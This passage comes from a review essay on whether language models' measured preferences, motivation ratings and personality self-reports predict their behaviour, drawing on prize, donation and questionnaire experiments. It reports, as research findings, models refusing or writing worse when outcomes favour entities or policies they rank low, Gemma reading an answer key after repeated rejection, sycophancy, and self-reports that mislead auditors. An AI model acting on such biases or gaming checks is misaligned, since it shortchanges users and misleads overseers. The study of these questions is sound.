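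The accuracy scores also leave out refusals, because the researchers had again pushed the models to comply. In a separate run without that push, Model C refused more often when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, and Model E cited its lack of support for an entity almost only with the ones it preferred least. These refusals could matter more than the accuracy effect, because getting no answer is worse for a user than a half-percentage-point drop in the chance of a correct one. Model D refused more often for the entities it preferred, which is hard to explain as acting on a preference.

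Slama and colleagues then tested models on agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps using tools. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance such as looking things up on the web, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Because these tasks are expensive to run, they used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, with five attempts per combination, for a total of 2,650 runs per model on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. They found no significant effect of preference on either test for any of the models.

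These samples are too small to detect an effect like the one on BoolQ. If a model solved half the GAIA tasks and every run were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points between preferred and non-preferred entities. On Cybench, the gap could be about 7 points. The actual figures depend on how many tasks each model solved, but they are probably much larger than the 0.6 points found for Model C. The researchers call the agentic test underpowered, and they found no sign that the effect of preference differed between BoolQ and the agentic tasks. The test is therefore evidence against a large effect on agentic work, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

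A different measure of effort gave a different result. In the Bitcoin experiment, Betley and colleagues made every transfer fail and counted how many times the model tried before giving up. In separate queries, they asked the models how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. Models tended to try more times for recipients they liked more, with correlations of .62 for Claude Opus 4.8, .50 for GPT-5.5 and .42 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts exclude runs in which the model refused.

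This test may be more sensitive than GAIA because the transfer is equally difficult whoever receives it, and the model alone decides when to stop trying. The preference question also closely matches the behaviour, which improves prediction in people too. But the experiment was exploratory, and with only about fifteen recipients, an observed correlation of .50 is compatible with a true value from roughly zero to .8. The recipients also differ in ways other than how strongly the models prefer them. For example, a model might retry less when sending money to the Chinese Communist Party because it treats errors on a sensitive payment as a reason for caution. The result justifies repeating the test with many more recipients.

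### Motivation ratings and the difficulty of tasks

The donation studies varied who would benefit, whereas Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,305 tasks, such as explaining code or counting to a billion, and asked five models to rate their motivation to do each one on a scale up to 100. The models were older or smaller, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

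The models' ratings were stable when the researchers asked for them twice. The two sets correlated at .88, and for four of the models, the two ratings of a task typically differed by about 5 points. The ratings also predicted choices. When told to choose one of two tasks and do it, the models tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task's rating was on average 12 points higher than the other's. The researchers stopped each model as soon as it had chosen, so the models never did the tasks in this part of the study.

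To measure performance, they gave the models each task separately and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 7 on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and apparent effort. Motivation ratings made before the task correlated at .33 with the average score. Ratings made afterwards correlated at .41, but by then the model's context included its own answer, so the later ratings may partly have been judgements of that answer's quality.

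Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation organises the models' behaviour, much as it does in people. A simpler explanation is that some tasks were less feasible than others, so low motivation ratings predicted poor results without causing them. The collection included 169 tasks that required physical action, 70 that a model ought to refuse and 83 that were repetitive or exhaustive. A model asked to count to a billion will probably report low motivation. It will also do badly, particularly since the researchers cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

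A mixture of feasible and unfeasible tasks could produce a correlation of this size by itself. Suppose that a share $p$ of the tasks is unfeasible, and that these tasks have ratings lower by $a$ and scores lower by $b$ on average. Suppose also that among tasks of the same kind, ratings and scores are completely unrelated, with standard deviations of $s_x$ and $s_y$. The correlation over all the tasks is then

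$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,a\,b}{\sqrt{\left(s_x^2 + p(1-p)\,a^2\right)\left(s_y^2 + p(1-p)\,b^2\right)}}$$

If a quarter of the tasks are unfeasible, and these have ratings 30 points lower and scores 1.4 points lower than the rest, with standard deviations of 15 and 1 within each group, the correlation is .34. These figures are invented, but none of them is extreme, so a correlation of .33 is possible even if a model's motivation doesn't affect how well it does any given task.

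The study contains evidence that something like this happened. The kind of task explained 68 percent of the variation in motivation ratings. When the researchers asked about the components of motivation, the models' confidence that they could do a task correlated at .78 with their overall motivation. Models often explained very low ratings with words such as "capable", "physical" and "illegal". A motivation rating may therefore contain a good deal of information about ability and permission, which both affect performance directly.

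Comparing ratings and scores within one kind of task would reduce this problem. Nahum and colleagues ran a stronger test in another part of the study, where they kept the tasks the same and tried to change the models' motivation. They added a one-sentence prefix to each task, such as an offer of $1,000 or a threat of punishment. The eight prefixes meant to motivate the models all raised the average rating, from 75 without a prefix to between 79 and 91.

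Performance did not rise with the motivation ratings. Across 40 combinations of eight motivating prefixes and five models, overall performance rose significantly in only one, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the competition prefix. Effort scores rose in a few more. The threat of punishment raised the average motivation rating by 12 points, while the average performance score fell from 5.41 to 4.87. If motivation ratings measured something that drives performance, raising them should usually have improved it.

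The promise of money also influenced these models' choices without improving their performance. When one of two tasks carried the $1,000 reward, models chose that task 81 percent of the time. When they carried out tasks with the same reward, their average score was slightly lower than without it.

Two prefixes designed to discourage the models had much more reliable effects. Calling the task meaningless or futile lowered the average motivation rating and reduced performance in all five models. But the futility prefix also told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", so a model that made less effort may simply have been following instructions. These prefixes are more useful as a positive control because they show that GPT-4o's scores could reflect a drop in effort. That makes the scoring a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement under the motivating prefixes, although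 good answers had less room to rise than to fall.

### Prediction without a known cause

A company could use motivation ratings to find tasks that a model is likely to do badly, even without knowing whether the cause is reluctance or inability. But trying to improve the work by raising the ratings would be a mistake, as the punishment prefix shows. The forecast could also fail on a new set of tasks, since much of the correlation might disappear if every task were feasible.

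Differences between tasks can hide an effect of preference on performance, as well as create a false one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview tended to choose harder tasks. If the model also works harder on tasks it likes, their difficulty could cancel out the extra effort, and its scores would seem unrelated to its preferences. A near-zero correlation across different tasks is therefore weak evidence that preferences don't affect performance.

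Keeping the task the same removes this problem in both directions. Slama and colleagues did this with BoolQ, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also changes only the outcome. Even then, changing the name in a prompt changes everything the model associates with that name. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause, and suggest that later studies look for one by altering the model's internal activity or the context of the request.

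## Do preferred outcomes make models write better?

Extra effort can make far more difference to an essay than to a yes-or-no question about a short passage, where a model usually either finds the answer or doesn't. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests whether models write better when good writing would bring about an outcome they prefer. It is the most direct controlled test of whether preferences measured by forced choice affect the quality of ordinary writing.

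The experiment required tasks on which a model can do better by trying harder, which ruled out the usual benchmarks. Ackerman reports that the most forceful prompt the researchers could devise, which told the model that its professional reputation was at stake, did not raise scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and programming. Models apparently do their best on these by default. The prompt improved four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems (reports on what caused a technical failure) and Chinese-to-English translations.

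### A contest with a prize

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with the same Thurstonian method as Mazeika and colleagues. They fitted them separately in four domains. In three, each outcome was saving a number of lives: people of some religion, people of some nationality, or animals of some species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies, such as a cap on carbon emissions or wider use of the death penalty. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of choices on average on pairs left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and domain.

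Most of the rankings were unsurprising. For example, the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. But Ackerman reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. Developers probably didn't train these preferences on purpose, and such preferences could do harm if they shaped a model's work.

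For each comparison, the researchers took one outcome from the top third of a model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of the animal domain and saving one cockroach near the bottom. One prompt tells the model that it is entering an essay competition, that the judges will see only the essay, and that the sponsor will pay to save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay comes first. The prompt then gives the topic and tells the model to stick to it and not mention the competition. The other prompt is identical, except that the sponsor will pay to save one cockroach.

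Three other language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) then judged which text was better, without seeing the prizes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority decided. There were 75 comparisons for every combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in total. The panel picked a winner in 3,865 of them. The win rate is the share of those 3,865 that one side won, so 50 percent means no difference.

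### Prizes, instructions and harmful causes

The table shows the prize comparison and three others that used the same tasks and judging procedure. Each percentage is the win rate of the side named first.

| Comparison | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility prize | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
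| Effort instruction or none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

Preferred prizes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models on four tasks. They set a strict threshold for each of the 28 combinations, because a few could otherwise pass by chance, and none of them passed. Even the 51.2 percent figure slightly exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would lower it to roughly 50.6 percent.

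The effort comparison makes it unlikely that this result arose because the models had no room to improve or because the judges couldn't recognise better work. Both prompts in this comparison offered the same prize, funding for a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, but one ended by urging the model to take the greatest possible care. That prompt produced better texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The three exceptions were all in translation, where the urging helped only four of the seven models, so the lack of a prize effect there is weaker evidence than in the other tasks.

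The role comparison is a subtler positive control than telling the model to try harder. One prompt ended by calling the model a world-class essayist, translator or other specialist, and the other called it a skilled one. The control passed in 10 combinations. The wording clearly affected essays and grant abstracts, but the intervals for postmortems and translations included 50 percent.

Neither of these controls shows that the models responded to the prize at all. To test this, the researchers used prizes that nearly any developer would have trained a model to reject, such as research on bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. They removed refusals and compared the remaining texts with those from a contest with no sponsor. The harmful prizes led to worse writing, so the sentence about the prize can affect quality. A harmless prize would have been a better comparison than no prize,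 because the prompts would then have differed only in whether the prize was harmful.

No prize improved the writing in any of the controls. The effort and role texts are instructions rather than prizes, and the harmful prizes made the writing worse. This leaves open whether the models are indifferent to these outcomes when they write or don't write better for any reward, even one they want.

There is some evidence for the second explanation. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on overall performance on difficult academic benchmarks, although it changed results on individual questions unpredictably. Promising $1,000 didn't improve performance in Nahum and colleagues' experiments either. An auditor may not care which explanation is right, since promised outcomes leave the work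 unchanged in both. But if no reward affects models' work, the fact that these prizes didn't affect it tells us little about forced-choice preferences in particular.

Possible losses may influence models more than possible gains. Nahum and colleagues found that in four of five models, the threat of losing money raised reported motivation, effort and performance more than the promise of gaining it. Zhou and Ackerman offered only gains. They could repeat the contest with a sponsor who has already promised money to save the pandas and will withdraw it if the essay loses.

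### Changes in the texts

To find out what the judges were responding to, Zhou and Ackerman measured features such as length and vocabulary directly, and had another language model compare samples of the texts on qualities specific to each task. This model didn't know which prompt had produced which text. Effort instructions made essays 17 words longer on average and postmortems 66 words longer. The instructions also led to rarer words, deeper arguments in essays and more concrete action items in postmortems. The judges tended to prefer texts with more of these features.

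The prizes had almost no detectable effect on the writing. No difference between texts written for high-utility and low-utility prizes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. With the prizes, 52.5 percent of all features moved in the direction the judges liked, which is about what chance would produce, compared with 88.1 percent for the effort instruction and 66.1 percent for the role. If a preferred prize had improved the writing in many small ways, as the word "world-class" apparently did, the percentage for prizes would probably have been higher too.

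If the prizes had any effect, it was most likely on grant abstracts. Abstracts written for preferred prizes were about five words longer and won 53.8 percent of the time, and harmful prizes damaged abstracts more than any other text. But with four tasks, one can easily reach 53.8 percent by chance, and abstracts written for high-utility prizes did no better than those written for the children's hospital.

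In the feature analysis, the judges favoured longer essays, abstracts and postmortems in the high-low prize, effort and harmful-prize comparisons. In the effort comparison, they also favoured fluent, clearly structured translations. The researchers checked translations for omissions and for correct terminology, names and numbers, but none of these features both improved markedly under the effort instruction and was associated with the judges' verdicts. The test therefore has no positive control for accuracy, and the judges might not have noticed if a model had checked the figures in a Chinese passage more carefully for a prize it preferred.

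If preferences drive effort, the win rate should be higher when a model's utilities for the two prizes are further apart. The gaps in utility ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, and each additional unit raised the win rate by an estimated 0.7 percentage points (95 percent interval from −1.8 to 3.2). That interval rules out a steep relationship but not a shallow one.

The researchers also divided the comparisons into ten groups by the size of the gap. The win rate was 49.6 percent in the group with the smallest gaps and 57.3 percent in the group with the largest. That was the highest of the ten, but the rate didn't rise steadily between them. Ackerman traces the high figure entirely to the policy domain and attributes it to worse writing for policies the models disliked. The models didn't write better for policies they preferred than for a contest with no stated outcome.

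This exception may be more important than its size suggests. In the other three domains, even the lowest-ranked prize saved a life, so the models were mostly comparing a good outcome with a better one. Only the policies included prizes that a model might prefer to prevent, such as a total ban on abortion or mass deportations. Together with the results for the harmful prizes, this suggests that an objectionable outcome can make a model's writing worse, although an attractive one doesn't improve it. If so, a campaign group could get a weaker grant proposal because its cause conflicts with the model's preferences.

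The evidence for this is still thin. The policy effect appears in one group out of ten, the researchers explained it only after seeing the data, and the size of the gap had no significant effect within the policy domain as a whole. Safety training may also explain the effect of the harmful prizes, since the model may have partly refused a request it seemed to accept. Researchers could separate dislike from safety training by using legal, harmless prizes that a model consistently ranks below doing nothing.

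### Objections to the result

A model may treat the sponsor and the threat to pandas as fictional. Ackerman replies that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. But safety training may make a model balk at bioweapons even in obvious fiction, which weakens this reply. He also reports that when models reasoned before writing, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged that the reasoning rarely mentioned suspicion and much more often took the contest at face value. This is better evidence, though a model can disregard a prize without mentioning that in its reasoning.

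More realistic prompts have their own problems. For example, a student could ask for help with a course and mention that passing it would lead to a career saving giant pandas. This is more believable than a sponsor who saves pandas in exchange for essays, but it measures how much the model values one more conservationist, which is much less certain than its preference for saving 60 pandas. A realistic prompt must also avoid hinting at what the researchers hope to find, because a model may respond to the hint.

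The models weren't already writing as well as they could, even though developers train chatbots to give everyone good answers, whatever the cause. Texts written with the effort instruction beat the baseline about three times in four. Texts written for high-utility prizes beat the same baseline only 48.6 percent of the time, with an interval from 45.7 to 51.4, so the prizes didn't improve the writing. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either, so a lack of time to consider the prize probably doesn't explain the result.

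The objection does apply to some extra tests that Zhou and Ackerman ran on standard benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, models solved 57.7 percent of problems when offered high-utility prizes, 59.5 percent when offered low-utility ones and 57.3 percent with no incentive. But the most forceful effort prompt hadn't raised scores on this benchmark either, so these results add little to the writing results.

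A subtler version of the objection concerns post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. Human writers often try harder for causes they care about, and a model could learn this pattern from their texts. Post-training might then remove the pattern by rewarding good answers to every request, while leaving the model's choices between outcomes intact. This would explain the result, which would still hold for the models people use because they have been through post-training. The preferences would then lack influence on the writing because of how developers train assistants, and a different kind of training could restore that influence.

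All seven models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't test this explanation. Ackerman sees no reason to expect that base models, which haven't, would act on their preferences more. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest evidence, a test by Berg and Kaiser of how far a model's choices depend on a positive or negative signal in its internal activity. The signal had almost no effect on choices in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, an open model, and the effect emerged during post-training. This result concerns one model's choices, not its effort, but it shows that post-training can strengthen the influence of such a signal rather than weaken it.

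The experiment also has no human baseline. People who enter an essay contest may write equally well for 60 pandas and for one cockroach because they want to win. Ackerman agrees that a comparison would be useful but thinks the point about models stands without one. It does stand as a description of these models' behavior, but if people behaved the same way, the result wouldn't show that models lack something people have.

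Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that larger models or other settings might give different results. This omission matters because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences. Still, the seven models in Zhou and Ackerman's study already had preferences coherent enough to predict most of their choices, and those preferences had no visible influence on their writing.

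### Whether the preferences are desires

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate people or animals. They add that preferences that look misaligned are therefore "not necessarily a safety concern". Ackerman has also gone further, saying that such preferences are likely not a concern and proposing that researchers assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

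Forced choices may reflect only a model's beliefs about what is valuable. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) lists this among several explanations for findings that other researchers have taken as signs of pleasure or pain in language models. Someone can believe that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without being moved by either figure. A model with only such beliefs would choose 60 pandas over one cockroach every time but write equally well for either outcome. Williams also considers role-play, in which a model works out what a character would feel and writes accordingly.

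A belief about value plausibly explains the contest results, but the results don't rule out desires. Williams points out that a motive can exist and still be outweighed by a stronger one. If a model mildly desires to save pandas but is much more strongly disposed to write a good essay for whoever asks, the contest would show no difference. The experiment is better evidence that any such desires are weak in this setting than that they don't exist.

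Some other behaviour does match what models report. In an experiment Williams discusses, Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. The models were more likely to use it in conversations that they tended to report as making them less happy, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. The tool let them leave a conversation they disliked, whereas in the essay contest they could affect the outcome only indirectly, by writing better. But Williams notes that the models may have ended conversations because they had learned that certain topics were inappropriate, and the same judgement could have shaped their reports.

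Jhaveri and colleagues argue that states resembling good or bad welfare already influence how models behave, whether or not models feel anything. In their preliminary experiments, repeatedly rejecting answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B made it express more frustration and break rules more often. It read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Frustration may not be the cause, because repeated rejection also gives a model a reason to look up the answer. Even if frustration is the cause, this doesn't contradict the contest results, because a model's conduct could depend on how its work is going and not on what a sponsor promises.

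The conclusion about safety goes further than the evidence. The contest gives some reassurance that a model won't quietly do worse work because success would help a nationality it ranks low. But a preference can also do harm when the model's job is to choose, a task that resembles a forced choice more than essay writing does. If a hospital let a model decide which patients to treat first, a ranking of nationalities could lead to discrimination even if every report the model wrote was equally good. Models that carry out long tasks also make many smaller choices, such as which supplier to contact or which complaint to answer first.

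### Effort and the content of an argument

The contest measured how well the models wrote and did not measure which conclusions they favoured. The prize was unrelated to the essay's topic, and the prompt told the model to keep the sponsor out of the text. The lack of an effect here is therefore compatible with the close match between the models' rankings and their advice about donations.

A model can also be more persuasive when it argues for its own opinion, even if its arguments for the other side are rated higher in quality. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of four models on subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they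 argued for the opinions they had given. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for the two sides, it more often rated those against the model's opinion as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

The quality results could mean that models work harder for positions they reject, and the debate results could mean the opposite, but both could have other explanations. Depending on the debate format, the judge picked the same side of a given question in an average of 78 to 86 percent of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing. The models may have won when arguing for their own opinions because the judge already shared those opinions. An argument for the less popular side may also need more evidence, whatever the model writing it believes.

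To test whether a preference affects content, researchers would have to let the model choose the conclusion. They could ask it to write a proposal for spending a conservation budget, name no species in the prompt, and count how often it gives the money to pandas. If it usually chose pandas, they would still need to check whether it was following its own ranking or common practice in conservation. Comparing models that rank the same species differently would help, because if the rankings affect the proposals, each model should tend to favour the species it ranks highest.

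## Personality questionnaires compared with behaviour

Psychologists often measure personality with questionnaires that ask people to describe themselves, and many researchers have given these questionnaires to language models. A common one is the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature". The model rates each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and its score for a trait is the average of its ratings for the statements about that trait.

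A rating scale is similar to a forced choice, because the model has to pick one of five numbers and can't answer, for example, that how forgiving it is depends on the offence. The main difference is that the model can rate itself 5 on two virtues instead of having to choose between them. This leaves more room for flattering self-descriptions, which post-training seems to encourage. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that the post-trained ones described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

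Models' answers look consistent from one questionnaire to another. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits and two about values such as security and benevolence. A model's trait rankings on the two questionnaires correlated at .77 on average, and its value rankings at .74.

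Models can easily tell what a questionnaire item is about, and may give similar ratings to items they recognise as similar. Song and colleagues tested this by rewriting the items to hide their subject. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in Big Five ratings before the rewriting and 24 percent afterwards. For the values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53 to 43 percent, though that drop could be chance. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) goes further and concludes that the traits underlying models' answers are largely arbitrary and very different from those underlying people's.

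### Broad traits and single acts

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, compared chatbots' questionnaire scores with users' impressions. They built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each prompt set one Big Five trait very high or very low, using phrases such as "extremely kind", and gave the chatbot one of five jobs, such as interviewing a job applicant or planning a trip. Each chatbot filled in three questionnaires, and one of 500 participants talked to it and then rated its personality.

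The three questionnaires gave similar results, with average correlations of at least .85. The chatbots' scores correlated with users' ratings at .58 for agreeableness, but only at .20 to .33 for the other four traits. The scores had almost no relationship with how users rated the quality of the interaction.

In 24 of the 25 combinations of trait and job, users rated chatbots with a high-trait prompt higher for that trait than chatbots with a low-trait prompt. Some of the differences were small. Extraverted tutors averaged 3.90 out of 5 for extraversion and introverted ones 3.60, whereas agreeable tutors averaged 4.10 for agreeableness and disagreeable ones 1.43. Tutoring probably gives a chatbot less opportunity to show extraversion than disagreeableness.

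The design also made low correlations likely. Only one person rated each chatbot. Each prompt described only one trait, so four-fifths of the chatbots rated their own extraversion without any instructions about it. The experiment shows that questionnaires are a poor substitute for asking users, but it isn't evidence that prompted personas fail to show in conversation.

Han and colleagues measured what models did instead of how they came across. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control to 12 post-trained models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In separate sessions, the models did tasks adapted from psychology:

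- To measure risk-taking, a card game asked how many of 32 cards the model would turn over, when some cards earned points and others lost them.
- To measure social bias, an association test asked the model to match names from two social groups with good or bad words.
- To measure honesty, the researchers asked factual questions and had the model rate its confidence twice. They checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether it stayed the same on review.
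- To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, they asked about moral dilemmas and then asked again after a user had disagreed.

Studies of people suggest the direction of most associations between a trait and a behaviour. For example, self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks. In models, about 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the human direction, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all associations, significant or not, 64 percent ran in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance.

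At the usual threshold, chance alone would make about 5 percent of associations significant. The scores may therefore carry some information about behaviour, but an auditor who read them the way a psychologist reads a person's scores would predict the wrong direction about half the time.

The model-by-model results depend on differences between runs of the same model. Each model answered under 27 settings, which combined three default system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repeats. The analysis could therefore show whether GPT-4o gives way to users more often under the settings in which it calls itself slightly more agreeable. Most people would want a personality test to predict whether an agreeable model gives way more often than a disagreeable one, which this analysis couldn't show. Post-training also makes a model's self-descriptions steadier from run to run, which leaves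 less variation to correlate with its behaviour.

### Asking about one specific act

Some of the same researchers later criticised the test on other grounds. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that even in people, broad traits only weakly predict single acts, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. They add that the earlier test gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, with little besides matching settings to connect them.

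Their alternative comes from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people form an intention to act based on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they feel they have. The intention then predicts the act, with a correlation of about .47 in people. Questions based on the theory name the act and its circumstances, as Ajzen and colleagues recommend. A Big Five item about risk might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the version based on the theory is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

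Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on the same four kinds of behaviour. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking at an average of .40. Under the same conditions, the best trait from the broad Big Five questionnaire reached only .06 or .07 for each task.

Sharing a conversation did matter for the specific questions. The table shows how well those questions predicted each behaviour, and how consistent the models' answers and behaviour were across the two kinds of session.

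| Behaviour | Prediction in one conversation | Prediction in separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Social bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

A model's questionnaire answers no longer predicted its sycophancy once they were removed from its context. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to adopt a policy they have just evaluated. Answering questions about deferring to others when uncertain works like a mild instruction to defer.

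Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

Two measures can't correlate strongly if either is inconsistent with itself. In the standard theory of psychological tests, the correlation between measures $x$ and $y$ has an upper limit:

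$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself. Using the consistency figures in the table, the limit is about .60 for honesty, .31 for risk-taking and zero for sycophancy. This is only a rough guide, because the repeats weren't identical: in one of the two sessions, the model could see its questionnaire answers while doing the task. But it suggests that the questions about honesty predicted nearly as much as they could, and that no questionnaire could have predicted differences in sycophancy between these runs.

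The honesty task was also the most like a questionnaire, since it consisted largely of the model rating its own confidence. Kocielnik and colleagues consider the honesty result provisional because they couldn't run one of their checks on it.

The researchers interpret the negative correlation for social bias as a pattern sometimes seen in people, in which those who try hardest to suppress a bias show more of it. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. They asked about two opposite policies, categorising without bias and going with intuition, and reversed the sign of the behaviour score to suit each policy. Suppose a model always has a bias score of 0.3, and rates the unbiased policy 5 and the intuitive one 2. Its behaviour score is then −0.3 under the first policy and +0.3 under the second, which produces a correlation of −1 although its bias never changed. In that case the model's good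 intentions wouldn't be making its bias worse, but its self-report would still mislead an auditor who trusted it.

### Replies to everyday requests

Song and colleagues came closer to ordinary chatbot use than a card-turning task does. They used 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each paired with five prewritten replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence if people who scored high on benevolence tended to rate it as similar to their own thinking.

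The models didn't write anything in this test. The researchers calculated how probable each model was to produce each reply word for word, and scored a trait or value $c$ by averaging over the queries that had a reply expressing it:

$$\text{score of } c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} L_q$$

Here $n$ is the number of those queries, and $L_q$ is the average log-probability of the replies to query $q$ that express $c$. If a model tends towards benevolent replies, benevolence should rank high on this score.

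The rankings from the replies correlated only weakly with those from the questionnaires, averaging .31 and .28 for the two values questionnaires and .26 and .11 for the two Big Five ones. The Big Five correlations ranged from −.80 to .90 across models, but a ranking of five traits is too short for any single model's correlation to mean much. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the replies and the questionnaires measure some of the same things, at least for people.

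This method could miss a value that a model does express. The probability of an exact reply depends on its message, length and phrasing, so a model may assign a low probability to a kind reply because it would have expressed the kindness in other words. Adjusting for length didn't close the gap between the two methods. The replies were also plausible, since the likeliest of the five typically ranked fourth when compared with ten the model had produced itself, but neither check accounts for phrasing.

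Post-training changed the reply rankings in similar ways in different models, which is some evidence that the scores contain more than noise. But those changes did not resemble the changes in the questionnaire answers. A shared shift in style could also explain these results. Song and colleagues place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing, and suggest analysing free text next.

### Personas from prompts and from training

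If a questionnaire and a task measure the same persona, changing the persona should change the results of both. Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable and checked whether sycophancy rose. They used logistic regression to estimate how well each score predicted whether the persona prompt was present. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had been given the persona by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. It reached 0.32 with other wordings of the persona, still far below the coefficient for self-reports. A persona of high self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

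The comparison lacks a positive control, such as an instruction to defer to the user. Without one, it isn't clear how far any prompt could have moved the sycophancy score.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 detailed character descriptions, hoping a stable identity would restore the link between answers and behaviour across sessions. The descriptions generally made the answers more consistent but didn't restore the link in any of the nine models that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from .53 to .38.

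Song and colleagues asked models to answer as members of demographic groups, and compared the resulting changes with real differences between groups in a European survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a persona aged 20 to 39, the match was .95 on one questionnaire and −.26 in the reply probabilities. Across eight personas, the averages were .60 and −.03. The personas changed the reply probabilities, but these changes did not resemble the differences between real groups.

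A persona can also come from training. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Myers-Briggs dimension that contrasts "Thinking" (deciding by logic and consistency) with "Feeling" (deciding by empathy and personal values). They trained two versions of each of four small models on 12,159 pairs of contrasting responses, rewarding the Thinking response in one version and the Feeling response in the other. For comparison, they also prompted the unmodified models to adopt one preference or the other.

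The table gives some results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first column shows how often the model chose the Feeling answer in a 46-item questionnaire. In the second task, it had to decide whether an indirect reply, such as "I'd rather just go to bed", meant yes, no, it depends or something unclear. In the third, it chose between two machines after seeing one payout from the first machine and three from the second.

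| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Feeling answers | Replies judged unclear | Chose the less-observed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63% | 24% | 74% |
| Feeling prompt | 93% | 6% | 63% |
| Feeling training | 83% | 72% | 31% |
| Thinking prompt | 9% | 3% | 79% |
| Feeling training with Thinking prompt | 11% | 33% | 66% |

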